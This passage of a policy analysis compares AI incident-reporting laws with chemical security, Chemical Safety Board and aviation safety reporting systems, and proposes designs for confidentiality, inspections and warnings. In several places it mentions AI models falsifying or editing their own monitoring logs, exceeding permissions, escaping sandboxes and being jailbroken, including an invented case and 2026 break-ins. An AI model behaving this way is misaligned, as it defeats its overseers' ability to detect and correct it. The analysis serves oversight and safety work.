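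The department called these documents Chemical-terrorism Vulnerability Information, or CVI. It limited access to people with a "need to know", meaning they needed the information for a job such as securing the plant, inspecting it or preparing to respond to an attack. They could be company employees, contractors, federal officials, or state and local officials, including police and firefighters. The department trained people to handle CVI before authorizing them to receive it.

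Congress exempted Chemical-terrorism Vulnerability Information (CVI) from FOIA and barred states from releasing it under their own records laws. In cases to enforce the chemical security program, courts had to treat CVI as if it were classified. The statute was less clear about what a neighbor could demand in a lawsuit over an injury, which would not be an enforcement case.

A chemical inventory that a company had to file under another law did not become protected as CVI just because the same figures appeared in its security plan. Firefighters could therefore learn what was in a building without seeing how its owners guarded it.

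The program's authority expired on July 28, 2023. The House had voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but Senator Rand Paul blocked a quick vote in the Senate. CISA, which ran the program, could then offer plants only voluntary help. It could no longer inspect them, require them to fix security gaps, or check the names of workers and visitors against the government's terrorism database.

The files remained after the program's authority expired, and six months later an intruder got into the system that held them. Their legal protection also became less certain. Congress had put the confidentiality rule in the same part of the law as the expired authority, so a FOIA requester could argue that the rule had expired too. CISA could answer that Congress never meant to expose the plans, and FOIA's general exemptions would probably still cover much of the material. Still, companies that give a government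 their most sensitive information need confidentiality protections that remain in force after the program collecting it ends.

### The explosion in West, Texas

On April 17, 2013, a fire broke out at a fertilizer company in West, a small town in Texas. About 20 minutes after the first report, ammonium nitrate in the building exploded. The blast killed 12 emergency responders and three other people, injured more than 260, and damaged or destroyed more than 150 buildings, including schools and a nursing home.

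Several governments had some information about the plant, or should have had it:

- **The state health department** had the company's annual chemical inventory, which reported up to 270 tons of ammonium nitrate.
- **EPA** had a risk management plan for the plant. Its scenarios concerned a leak of ammonia gas, because EPA's program covers ammonia but not ammonium nitrate.
- **Homeland Security** had nothing. The company was supposed to report any stock above 400 pounds to the anti-terrorism program and had not done so. The state's inventory listed 1,350 times that amount, but the state and federal governments didn't routinely compare their lists.

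The Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, found that the volunteer firefighters had no plan for a fire at the plant and hadn't learned enough about how ammonium nitrate can explode. They had worried more about the ammonia tanks.

What responders know can change the outcome of a fire. When a warehouse containing ammonium nitrate caught fire in Bryan, Texas, in 2009, responders let it burn and evacuated a large area, and nobody died. The ammonium nitrate in Bryan did not explode, so the same decision might not have saved everyone who died in the explosion in West, but it would have kept firefighters away from the building.

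The chemical inventory in West, Texas, existed and officials were free to share it, so secrecy wasn't the main problem. The tonnage meant little without someone to explain that a fire could set off an explosion and that the fire crew should stay back. A similar failure would occur if an AI company's incident report sat unread at Cal OES.

Texas responded by restricting access further. In 2014 the state attorney general's office, citing a state security law, ruled that the health department had to withhold chemical inventories it had previously released. The attorney general said residents could still ask the companies directly.

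The case also gave the security argument some support. In 2016 the federal agency that investigates arson concluded that someone had set the fire deliberately, though the Chemical Safety Board had not determined a cause and nobody has been convicted. Chemical companies cited the arson finding when they asked EPA to reconsider its 2017 disclosure rule. If the finding is right, the attacker was able to choose the building without the worst-case scenario that the firefighters badly needed.

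### The Chemical Safety Board

The Board began work in 1998. It has a few dozen employees and a budget of about $14 million a year. It sends investigators to serious accidents, demands documents and testimony if necessary, and publishes its findings with recommendations for companies, regulators and industry bodies. It can't fine companies or write safety rules. It has investigated more than 170 accidents and issued more than 1,000 recommendations.

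For its first two decades, the Board learned about many accidents from the news. It adopted a reporting rule in 2020, after a court ordered it to. A company must now report an accidental release to the air within eight hours if it kills someone, seriously injures someone or causes at least $1 million in property damage. The report is short and includes the time and place, a brief description, the chemical involved, the number of dead and seriously injured, and whether there was an evacuation. The company can correct it without penalty within 30 days.

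This report resembles the invented company's March notice, but it is easier to use. It names the chemical, while an AI notice doesn't have to name the model, and its casualty count and damage estimate help the Board decide which accidents to investigate. By early 2025 the Board had received more than 400 reports, or roughly 90 a year. It opens only a handful of full investigations each year. For the rest, it publishes a list with the facility, date, place and kind of harm. In January 2025 it also began publishing short accounts of accidents it had not fully investigated, starting with 26.

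A short notice can be enough if it brings in people who can find out the rest. The Board, unlike Cal OES, has the power to collect the evidence itself, so the company doesn't have to work out the cause within eight hours or volunteer an explanation that its lawyers would rather leave out.

Under the Clean Air Act, nobody can use the Board's conclusions, findings or recommendations as evidence in a lawsuit for damages over an accident it investigated. The public can read the Board's account of what went wrong, but an injured worker who sues has to prove the case with other evidence, such as witnesses and company records. SB 53, by contrast, shields reports from the public but not from use in court.

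The Board can publish its findings more easily than an agency could publish the April report. The Board often takes years to explain how a plant blew up, and by then the plant may no longer exist. Most of the lessons concern maintenance or design. An attacker could exploit some of those weaknesses elsewhere, but usually only by tampering with another plant in person. A description of how to hide from an AI monitor could help an attacker act remotely against several companies at once.

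In 2025 the White House proposed closing the Board and giving it no money for the next fiscal year. A year later the Board was still working, but the administration still wanted to close it, according to Maui News' *Trump administration wants to close the watchdog investigating West Virginia's chemical disasters*. On May 26, 2026, a chemical tank failure in Longview, Washington, killed 11 people. The administration had moved to eliminate the Board before that accident, according to Ludwig's (2026) *Trump Moved to Eliminate Chemical Safety Board Before Deadly Spill Killed 11*.

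Chemical releases that injured or killed people rose by nearly 50 percent in recent years, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' news item *Chemical Accidents Rise as Trump Admin Proposes Weakening Safety Rules* (2026). Companies may have become better at reporting, and the Board can only recommend changes, so the increase doesn't mean that the Board has failed. But if the Board closed, the reporting rule would lose most of its value, because no other federal agency exists solely to find out why chemical accidents happen.

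### Matching the form of access to the reader

The chemical rules set separately who may see information and in what form. Each form of access guards against a different misuse. A ban on copying makes it harder to assemble a national list of targets. An ID check leaves a record that could help police afterward, and it may deter some people from coming. Residents can learn from the address checker that they have reason to ask more questions, but not how many people a leak could kill.

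Readers of an AI incident report also need different parts of it. Engineers at other companies need the warning about editable logs but not the April transcripts. A federal laboratory trying to reproduce the model's behavior would need the transcripts, and might be able to study them in something like a reading room. Lawmakers may only need to know whether the agency warned anyone.

Deciding what to share is also harder for AI incidents than for chemical hazards, because the engineers who most need a warning about a monitor work for the reporting company's rivals. A chemical plant's neighbors rarely compete with it, and proof of address is enough to show that someone lives near a chlorine tank. An agency sharing AI reports would have to separate the details rivals need for safety from those that would help them copy a product.

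Sorting also requires working offices. Local emergency planning committees are supposed to give residents chemical information and write the plans that firefighters use. In a 2023 survey that EPA cites, 2,554 committees were active and about 1,236 were inactive or of unknown status. So in up to a third of these areas, the committee responsible for providing the information may no longer meet.

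## How aviation reporting protects and uses information

The pilot who caused a near miss often knows the most about it. US aviation therefore separates compulsory reports of accidents from voluntary reports of mistakes. The two kinds of report go to different recipients and have different rules on punishment.

An aircraft's operator must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) of an accident, which means a death, a serious injury or substantial damage to the aircraft, and of certain serious incidents, such as a fire in flight. The operator must preserve the wreckage, flight recorders and other records, and file a written report within 10 days of an accident. The NTSB investigates independently and can't fine anyone or write safety rules. The NTSB's *FY2027 Budget Submission* lists 416 employees in September 2025, down from a high of 445 in fiscal year 2024. The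 same staff also investigate railroad, highway, ship and pipeline accidents.

Voluntary reports can go to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA runs, or to programs inside the airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which writes and enforces the safety rules, takes part in the airline programs.

| | Accident notice | ASRS report | Airline program |
|---|---|---|---|
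| Source | Aircraft operator | Anyone in aviation, mostly pilots | Airline employees and flight recorders |
| Compulsory | Yes | No | No |
| Recipient | NTSB | NASA | The airline, with access for the FAA |
| Can a recipient penalize the reporter? | No | No | The FAA can, within limits it has set |
| Position in a lawsuit | Litigants can use the facts but not the NTSB's conclusions | NASA destroys the original | Courts have disagreed |

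### An ASRS report from receipt to database

ASRS grew out of a warning that stayed inside one company. On December 1, 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance, descended too early on the way to Dulles Airport near Washington, and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone aboard. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). Similarly, if the invented AI company fixed its editable log and told nobody, other developers would not be warned about the problem.

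The FAA started a reporting program in 1975 and the next year brought in NASA, which cannot punish pilots, to run it. The FAA recognized that "its regulatory and enforcement roles would discourage" people from trusting the program, according to an FAA statement quoted in AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*.

Suppose a pilot misreads a confusing chart and flies too low. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes what happens to the pilot's report:

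1. The pilot files it online or by mail. The top of the form, called the identification strip, has the pilot's name and address. NASA stamps the report with the date and time it arrived.
2. Two analysts read it within five working days and decide how much more work it needs. The analysts are experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics. If the report describes a hazard, they can send an alert without identifying the pilot.
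3. If the report merits full analysis, an analyst describes it in standard terms and may telephone the pilot with questions. NASA combines several reports of the same event into a single record.
4. NASA returns the strip to the pilot as proof of filing and removes the identifying details from its own files.
5. After a final check, the anonymous account goes into a public database, and NASA destroys the original.

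NASA keeps a pilot's name only long enough to ask questions about the report. After that, a hacker, journalist or plaintiff's lawyer can't get the name from NASA, but nobody can ask the pilot anything more if the report turns out to matter more than it first seemed. Cal OES, by contrast, can keep a company's name and full report indefinitely.

NASA generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million since 1976. In February 2026, a slower month, it received 8,846, including 4,695 from airline and air taxi pilots, 266 from controllers and 260 from mechanics.

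According to the same newsletter, the program issued 36 alerts that month and has issued more than 8,150 since it began, or about one for every 280 reports. Alerts go to whoever can fix the problem. After an alert about confusing markings at Los Angeles airport, the airport said it would enlarge and move a painted X on a closed stretch of pavement. But NASA can't order anyone to act on an alert.

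It is unclear how many people do this work. NASA says its analysts have more than 600 years of combined aviation experience but doesn't say how many analysts there are. An old InvestigateWest article reported that a team of about 10 part-time experts reviewed every report but fully processed only 20 percent. At today's volume, with two readers per report, 10 full-time analysts would each have to read about 95 reports a day, so most reports can get only a quick look.

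### Limits of the penalty waiver

Many pilots file ASRS reports partly to protect themselves. Section 91.25 of the federal aviation rules (Code of Federal Regulations, 2014) bars the FAA from using these reports, or information derived from them, in enforcement actions. The rule does not protect information about accidents or crimes, and NASA refers reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA.

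A separate FAA policy helps a pilot even if the FAA learns of the violation in some other way, such as from a controller. The FAA may still record a violation, but it won't fine the pilot or suspend the pilot's certificate if four conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the past five years.
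- The pilot can prove that the report went to NASA within 10 days of the violation, or of when the pilot learned or should have learned of it.

The returned identification strip provides that proof. Because the FAA can still record a violation, a pilot who relies on the waiver may not be able to use it again for five years. The waiver applies only to the FAA, so an airline can still discipline the pilot and an injured passenger can still sue.

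### Airline programs and Part 193

NASA's independence makes pilots more willing to report, but it also prevents the FAA from asking the reporting pilot to retrain or the airline to change a procedure. The airline programs are less independent but allow that kind of follow-up.

In the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), employees report mistakes and hazards to their own airline. When American Airlines began its version in 1994, a committee from the airline, the FAA and the pilots' union met weekly to review the reports, with names removed. The committee could warn pilots, change procedures or recommend training. A pilot who reported a minor, inadvertent violation could usually expect at most a letter of correction from the FAA.

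Under Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA), airlines routinely analyze flight recorder data for trends. According to the Department of Transportation, the FAA won't use that data to penalize an airline or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts.

Airlines once let FAA staff look at FOQA data on airline premises but not take it away, because they feared that someone would obtain it under FOIA. Congress responded in 1996 with a law now codified at 49 U.S.C. 40123. It forbids the FAA to disclose voluntarily provided safety information if the agency finds that disclosure would discourage people from providing it, that the information helps the agency do its job, and that withholding it is consistent with safety and security.

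The FAA's *Protection of Voluntarily Submitted Information* (2001) created the rules for applying that law, known as Part 193. Once the FAA designates a program for protection:

- The FAA refuses FOIA requests for the information.
- Another federal agency can have it only after promising in writing to protect it and to limit access to people who need it for safety or security.
- If someone subpoenas the information, the FAA contacts the submitter. It won't release anything unless they both agree or a court orders it to.
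- The FAA may still publish anonymous summaries to explain a new rule. It may also disclose information to correct a danger that would otherwise continue, or to help a criminal investigation.

California's SB 53 requires neither the written promise nor the subpoena warning. Part 193 also excludes anything a regulation requires a company to submit. A similar rule in California would protect the voluntary April report but not the compulsory March notice.

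Some commenters on the FAA's proposal wanted reporting to be compulsory instead. The FAA replied that a company under a legal duty "tends to report exactly what is required and nothing more." Others objected that secrecy would stop the public from monitoring the agency. The FAA agreed that the public has an interest in monitoring it, but argued that it would not receive the information at all without protection.

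### The Cali and Lexington rulings

Part 193 restricts what the FAA can disclose, but a crash victim's family can ask the airline for its copy of a report. Federal judges have disagreed about whether the airline must hand it over.

American Airlines Flight 965 crashed near Cali, Colombia, in December 1995, killing 159 people. Families sued, and the airline withheld 23 documents from its ASAP program. Marcus, a federal judge in Florida, rejected the airline's claim that the documents were private self-criticism, because the FAA and the pilots' union also received them. But he recognized a new privilege for ASAP documents (*In Re Air Crash Near Cali, Colombia on December 20, 1995*, 1997).

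The families had suggested a protective order that would seal the reports and hide pilots' names. Marcus thought this would not be enough, because pilots would write less candidly if they expected an opponent in court to read their reports. Many of the reports described minor errors that nobody would otherwise have written down, so denying the privilege might produce little evidence in the long run.

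The families could overcome the privilege by showing in detail why they needed the documents and that they couldn't get the information elsewhere. Marcus would then read the documents in private and decide whether to release them. The ruling mentions earlier reports warning the airline about hazards on the approach to Cali as an example of what might be vital to the families' case.

The second case arose from the crash of a Comair jet in Lexington, Kentucky, in August 2006, which killed 49 people. Families wanted Comair's ASAP reports to help show that lax safety practices had contributed. The FAA, Southwest Airlines and a national pilots' union backed Comair's attempt to withhold the reports, according to Claims Journal (2008). Forester (2008) ruled for the families in *In re Air Crash at Lexington, Kentucky, August 27, 2006*.

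The law firm Holland & Knight's *Court Holds Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) Materials Not Protected by Privilege* (2008) describes the court's reasoning. Congress had written section 40123 to keep information from the general public and had not created a privilege. Giving the reports to the families under a confidentiality order did not release them to the public. Part 193, which the FAA issued four years after the Cali ruling, expressly allowed disclosure under a court order. Federal courts in Colorado and New York had already rejected similar claims in 2005 and 2007.

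Both judges were trial judges, so neither ruling binds other courts. They disagreed mainly about whether a confidentiality order protects candor well enough. Comair had warned that without a privilege the program would "wither and die," and the head of the pilots' union said the ruling could destroy it nationwide. ASAP has survived, and the Air Charter Safety Foundation (2026), for example, still publishes trends from business aviation operators' reports. The program's survival doesn't show that people write as frankly as they would with a privilege, because nobody can count the details they leave out.

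The Flight Safety Foundation, an industry-supported safety group, has asked legislatures for a limited exception from discovery. By contrast, Rapoport and Teich (2023) argue in *The Erosion of Secrecy in Air Disaster Litigation* that the public should know about wrongful conduct and its legal consequences. They represent plaintiffs, and Rapoport was lead trial lawyer in the only Lexington case that went to trial.

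An AI company should expect the Lexington result for its April report, because the state AI laws also exempt reports from public access without making them privileged. Even a judge who preferred Marcus's approach might protect less of the report than the company hoped, because the company's transcripts existed before it wrote to the state, whereas a pilot's account of a minor error is often the only record of it.

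### NTSB reports as evidence

Federal law takes a third approach to the work the NTSB itself publishes. No one may use any part of the Board's report on an accident as evidence in a lawsuit for damages over that accident. This report contains the Board's conclusions and the probable cause. The NTSB's rules treat its investigators' factual reports separately, and litigants can use those. Investigators may testify about the facts they found but not give opinions about the cause. The rules aim partly "to avoid embroiling the Board in controversial issues" outside its duties, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2011).

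Families can therefore read the official explanation of a crash, but they need other evidence to prove it in court. The same is true of the Chemical Safety Board's findings.

### The collision near Reagan National Airport

On January 29, 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and a regional jet collided about half a mile from Reagan National Airport, near Washington, killing all 67 people aboard both aircraft. The helicopter was following Route 4, a path along the Potomac River that passed close to the approach to one of the airport's runways.

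Six weeks later, the NTSB said it had found 15,214 "close-proximity events" between helicopters and commercial airplanes near the airport from October 2021 to December 2024, according to KBIA (2025). The airport had 944,179 commercial operations in that time. In 85 of the events, the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically.

The final investigation found evidence of the danger in many separate systems. Price (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, presented the results for the NTSB group that examined safety data:

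| Source | What it recorded near the airport | Average rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reports from people, in several systems including ASRS and ASAP | Close calls between airplanes and helicopters | More than 18 a year |
| Collision-avoidance equipment on aircraft | Urgent instructions to pilots to avoid another aircraft | 15 a month |
| FAA risk-detection software | Airplane and helicopter within 1 nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically | 390 a month |
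| Software that replays flight paths | Airplane and helicopter within 1,000 feet | 65.6 a month |
| Software that replays flight paths | Airplane and helicopter within 500 feet | 5.6 a month |

The figure of 15,214 also works out to 390 a month, so it almost certainly came from the FAA's risk-detection software rather than from pilots' reports. But in March 2025, according to FlightGlobal, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy called the source "a voluntary safety reporting system that FAA could have used any time."

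There were far fewer written reports, but they described what was going wrong: complex airspace, poor radio communication, helicopters flying too high, and problems when one controller handled both helicopters and airplanes. All of these featured in the collision. The aircraft collided at about 278 feet, on a stretch of Route 4 where helicopters were supposed to stay below 200 feet. The helicopter crew missed parts of two radio messages about the jet. Homendy (2026) told Congress in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* that one controller was handling both kinds of traffic, although the tower had enough staff to split the job.

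The NTSB group found several reasons why this information had not led to action:

- **The data was scattered.** The FAA, the airlines and the Army had limited awareness of one another's information. Nobody used some of the systems to track close encounters before the crash.
- **There was no standard definition of a close encounter.** Even the NTSB's early estimates conflicted with later ones.
- **The helicopter operators didn't know.** The Army's safety system showed no near misses in the area, and operators were not aware that their helicopters had set off collision warnings in airliners.
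- **The FAA's air traffic arm had no duty to share.** The FAA required airlines to collect and share information about hazards with outsiders, but its guidance for its own air traffic staff did not.
- **Staff were afraid to speak up.** Investigators found that people feared retaliation for raising safety problems.

Controllers at the airport had recognized the danger anyway and formed a working group after an earlier incident in which an airplane came within 200 feet of a helicopter. The group recommended moving or removing Route 4, but the FAA did neither, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation*.

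The NTSB's final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), lists as part of the probable cause the FAA's placement of Route 4, its failure to regularly review routes and available data, and its failure to act on recommendations to reduce the risk. The report makes 50 recommendations, 33 of them to the FAA. The FAA closed part of the route after the crash.

Hindsight makes the warning look clearer than it was. The NTSB knew which airport and which kind of encounter to search for, while the FAA watches hundreds of airports and many kinds of risk. But that doesn't excuse the FAA's handling of the working group's proposal, which named the route. More staff might not have helped. The FAA's aviation safety organization alone had 7,477 employees a year later, according to the FAA's *2026 AVS Workforce Plan* (2026). The FAA had the data, the expertise and the power to move the route,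 but it wasn't required to respond to the people who asked it to do so.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

ASRS depends on a huge number of mostly minor reports. If a wider law brought Cal OES 40 incident reports a year, that would be about as many as NASA receives in three hours. At NASA's rate of one alert for every 280 reports, Cal OES would issue one every seven years. That rate would be far too low, because each AI incident report should be much more serious. With so few reports, a state can't wait for a pattern to emerge, so its reviewers would have to look for a lesson in every report.

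Aviation events also repeat. In the Air Charter Safety Foundation's reports, flying at the wrong altitude and coming too close to other traffic were the two largest categories in 2024, 2025 and 2026. Airports, routes and aircraft types can stay in use for decades, so a lesson from one year usually applies the next. AI developers may replace a model within months, and the old model's unusual behavior may disappear with it. Mistakes in the systems around a model, such as leaving a log editable, are more likely to recur, and reports about them are the most like aviation reports.

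The penalty waiver works because pilots need their certificates to earn a living. A large AI developer has no such license, and it has less to fear from a fine than from lawsuits and bad publicity, which the aviation waiver doesn't prevent. The waiver would also do little for the company's engineers, because the state penalties fall on the company. Engineers are more likely to fear losing their jobs, which whistleblower rules address.

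Copying the aviation waiver's exclusions would leave even fewer AI incidents covered. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, and most such events would count as accidents in aviation, which the waiver excludes. Only incidents of deception, and near misses that the state laws don't cover, resemble what pilots report to NASA.

NASA can also receive several accounts of one event from people with different interests. A pilot may blame a confusing instruction, and the controller who gave it may file a report too. A state AI agency will usually have a single account, from the company with the most to lose, unless an employee or a victim comes forward. Removing that company's name would do much less to conceal who filed the report than removing a pilot's name does, since only about six companies are likely to file.

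A state agency could easily copy the practice of questioning the reporter before deleting the name, but it would help less than it does in aviation. A company may answer a reviewer's questions through its lawyers, and a plaintiff could still demand the company's own records.

Automatic recording could matter more than reports from people. Near Reagan National, software found about 67 encounters a year in which aircraft came within 500 feet of each other, nearly four times the number of close calls that people reported. AI developers could count how often their models try to exceed their permissions and let officials inspect the data on the developers' premises, as airlines did with Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA) data. The model in the invented case edited its log, which a pilot can't do to a radar record, so these counts would be less reliable than aviation's unless developers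 kept the records out of the models' reach.

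## How AI incident reporting could be designed

Each of the other three fields has something for an AI reporting law to copy. The table compares the state AI laws with the closest system in each field:

| | AI: three state laws | Cybersecurity: CIRCIA | Chemical accidents: Chemical Safety Board | Aviation: ASRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Cal OES, DIGIT, or the Illinois emergency agency and Attorney General | CISA | The Board | NASA |
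| Protection from records requests | Exempt under state law | Exempt under federal and state law | Little, since the Board publishes the basic facts itself | NASA removes names and destroys the original |
| Protection from lawsuits | None in the reporting laws | No discovery of reports or use as evidence | No use of the Board's findings in damages suits | No original left to demand |
| Limits on penalties | None | No penalty based solely on a report, with exceptions | None, but the Board can't fine anyone | FAA can't use reports, except on accidents and crimes |
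| Expert analysis | "Review", which the laws don't define | Immediate review for continuing threats | Full investigation of a few accidents a year | Two experienced analysts read every report |
| Publications | Yearly anonymized summary | Anonymized warnings | Named accidents and full findings | Alerts and anonymous accounts |

CIRCIA offers the most legal protection, though its reporting requirement hasn't taken effect. The Chemical Safety Board depends least on what a company chooses to write.

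### The 2025 California report

Governor Newsom asked for a study of frontier AI policy in September 2024, the month he vetoed an earlier AI safety bill, SB 1047. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), completed before lawmakers passed SB 53, recommended that a reporting system start with a tightly defined set of harms, because loose criteria had sometimes buried important reports in other fields. The agency would study the reports it received and widen the criteria later.

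They expected some companies not to report even when the law required it, as has happened with vaccine reactions, and suggested safe harbors, which protect people from penalties if they come forward. They also thought agencies might need authority to share anonymized findings with other developers, and enough staff to investigate. They cited an estimate that handling mandatory cyber incident reports would cost CISA billions of dollars over ten years.

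SB 53 starts with narrow reporting requirements, but it has no safe harbor and doesn't explicitly authorize the agency to warn other developers. Starting narrow also makes it harder to widen the requirements later, because the agency can't learn from reports which events the law leaves out if it receives almost no reports of them. The Hugging Face break-in became an argument for wider reporting only because the companies involved had disclosed it themselves. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, considers the law's failure to cover the break-in a mistake, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

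A tight definition of an incident can include events that cause no actual harm. Lawmakers could list a few specific near misses, such as theft of a model's weights, an agent leaving its sandbox, or a model falsifying a monitoring record. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts near misses as incidents, though it notes that experts had not agreed on a definition by July 2025.

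The early proposals also focused on models that companies had released. Bommasani and colleagues described reporting as a way to monitor the effects of deployed models, and *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would have applied only after deployment. The break-ins of 2026 came from models that companies were still testing.

### Evidence that stays with the developer

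A state could get the details it needs about an incident without storing sensitive records. The developer would send a short notice, keep the logs and transcripts, and let the state's experts examine them on the developer's premises. A hacker who broke into Cal OES would find only the notice. Airlines once let FAA staff study flight recorder data on similar terms.

An Illinois clause about audits already contains much of the legal language for this. From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly requires each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of the documents the developer publishes. But the developer may require the auditor to work on its premises and may restrict note-taking, copying and the removal of material.

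Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send one to the emergency management agency and the Attorney General. The developer must also describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing that information.

The clause would need changes to work for incidents. An annual audit might not cover a March incident until the following winter, so notice of a serious incident would have to trigger an inspection within weeks. The audit also checks whether the developer followed the rules on its safety framework, not whether it reported its incidents. The framework has to cover how the developer identifies and responds to incidents, so an auditor might come across an unreported one, but the law doesn't require the auditor to look for one.

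The developer also chooses the auditor. Illinois bars financial ties between the two and prohibits payment that depends on the audit's result, but a developer can still replace a critical auditor the next year. The state should choose the inspector for an incident.

The developer also makes the redactions, and the state has no right to demand the full report, although lawmakers exempted any unredacted copy the state holds from open-records requests. According to LegiPlex's summary, California's vetoed SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General see the unredacted audit report on request. SB 53 originally required audits from 2030, but lawmakers removed that requirement before the bill passed, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*.

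An inspector who is banned from copying a log may also be unable to prove later what it contained. A cryptographic hash would help. Software calculates this short string of characters from a set of files, and changing even one character in the files produces a different string. If the invented company put the hash of its evidence in the March notice, an inspector could confirm in April that the files hadn't changed since. The hash would reveal nothing useful about the transcripts. But it couldn't show that the files were accurate or complete to begin with, which matters when a model has falsified one of them.

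Inspections are slower and more expensive than reading an attachment, and evidence left with the company could disappear if the company failed or lost its files. Inspections may also be unnecessary, since Bommasani and colleagues thought companies could give governments sensitive commercial information at little risk, provided the government had good information security. But the break-in at CISA showed that this condition is hard to meet.

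### Protecting the report but not the facts

A state could follow CIRCIA in its own courts by protecting the report but not the underlying records. Companies would then have less reason to keep their reports short, but an injured patient could not use the report as a clear admission.

The hard case is when the original records are missing or false, like the log in the invented incident. Lawmakers could let a judge release the report, or the inspector's findings, if the plaintiff showed that no reliable original existed. A company that preserved its evidence would then be better protected than one that didn't.

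Limiting the state's own use of reports is a separate choice, and fines alone could give a company reason to want such a limit. Suppose the invented company thinks that if it files, there is a 40 percent chance that California and New York will each fine it $1 million for breaking its safety framework. The expected cost of filing is $800,000. If it hides the incident, it thinks it has a 10 percent chance of being caught and paying the same $2 million plus $3 million for failing to report in three states. The expected cost of hiding is $500,000, which is $300,000 less than filing.

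If the law barred penalties for framework violations based on a timely report, reporting an incident would carry no expected fine, while hiding it would still cost $500,000. The percentages in this example are invented, and a large developer fears lawsuits more than fines, but the example shows how a penalty for the underlying failure can make the penalty for concealing it less effective.

A company should lose the protection if it deliberately filed late or left out what it knew, or if it was reckless, meaning that it knew of a serious danger and ignored it. The invented company would be reckless if an engineer had warned in December that the model could edit its log and a manager had decided to do nothing. The FAA's waiver for pilots similarly covers only inadvertent violations.

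An exception for recklessness may leave a company's lawyers cautious about reporting, because they can't know in advance how an attorney general will judge the company's conduct. Lawmakers could require the attorney general to prove recklessness with evidence other than the report, but some careless companies would then escape fines they deserved.

GovAI recommends piloting safe harbors, which makes sense because nobody knows how much more companies would disclose under them. But with about six companies and a few dozen reports, a pilot might not produce a clear answer.

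### An intake office that can't punish

Pilots report to NASA partly because NASA can't punish them. California's lawmakers first took a different approach with SB 53, whose July 2025 version would have sent incident reports to the Attorney General, according to a California State Assembly analysis. A later Assembly analysis describes a system run by the emergency services office instead.

That change partly separated the collection of reports from enforcement in California, as aviation does by having NASA collect reports, although Cal OES may still forward reports to the Attorney General. Illinois has no such separation, because developers also file reports with its Attorney General.

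A fuller version would let the intake office keep voluntary details to itself unless it found signs of concealment or recklessness. But the office that understands the problem couldn't order anyone to fix it. NASA has the same limitation, and the Reagan National collision shows that a warning can fail to prevent an accident even when it reaches an agency with the power to act. Separation could add another step where a report might be delayed.

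A duty to reply would reduce that risk. If the intake office recommended a repair, the developer would have perhaps 30 days to accept it or explain in writing why not. The FAA did not have to answer the controllers who proposed moving the helicopter route. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, which draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries, also considers how systems run by regulators differ from those run by other kinds of agencies.

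### Shared experts and shorter retention

Three states are about to hire from a small pool of specialists to read many of the same reports. If reviewing 40 incidents a year takes two full-time specialists, three states reviewing the same 40 separately would need six, while a shared team would need two.

States have shared security staff before through the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, the national threat-monitoring body that Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page describes. The body lost its federal funding in late 2025, which is a good reason not to make a shared AI team depend on one government's budget. Illinois and New York can charge large developers for the cost of running their laws, so they could pay for the team from those fees.

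Bommasani and colleagues suggested that states could use the technical infrastructure and expertise of federal AI institutions for standardized risk evaluations. A federal team would have better access to classified information and would need no new permission from California or Illinois to read incident reports, but it would be subject to changes in White House policy. A state-owned team would be more independent, but a thief or a careless employee could expose reports from every state at once. Keeping transcripts at the developer reduces the damage in either case.

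It also makes retention limits easier to accept. The state could delete detailed findings after two years and keep only a short account of the failure, while the developer kept the evidence for ten years. Deletion would have to pause during a pending lawsuit or investigation, because a court might need the records.

### Fast warnings to other developers

Acting quickly on reports matters because different developers' models often have the same weaknesses. Bommasani and colleagues note that a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safeguards, often works on other companies' models too. They recommend telling those who can fix a specific vulnerability before disclosing it more widely. New York's Department of Financial Services similarly warned insurers about thefts through online quote forms.

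Some developers can already warn one another without the state. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), an agreement whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI covers exploitable flaws, unauthorized access to frontier models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The editable log would probably count as an exploitable flaw. But the Institute found the details of how companies use the agreement unclear, so a state can't assume that a warning went out. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, from the industry's Frontier Model Forum, also stresses getting actionable information to the right people in time.

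The main drawback of a state warning is that it can reveal which developer had the incident. If an agency writes to six developers only after one of them has an incident, each of the other five has at least a one-in-five chance of guessing the source. The agency could instead send all six a list of ten technical questions every month, drawing most of them from published research and government tests. A question prompted by an incident, such as "Can any model write to the records your monitor reads?", would then not show that anything had happened.

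A monthly list might make engineers treat an urgent question as routine, so a serious danger would still need its own alert. Early warnings will also sometimes be wrong, because they rely on notices that companies write within 72 hours. An engineer who checks a log's permissions unnecessarily loses only an afternoon, but it would be much harder to justify telling six companies to shut down a product because of an unconfirmed notice.

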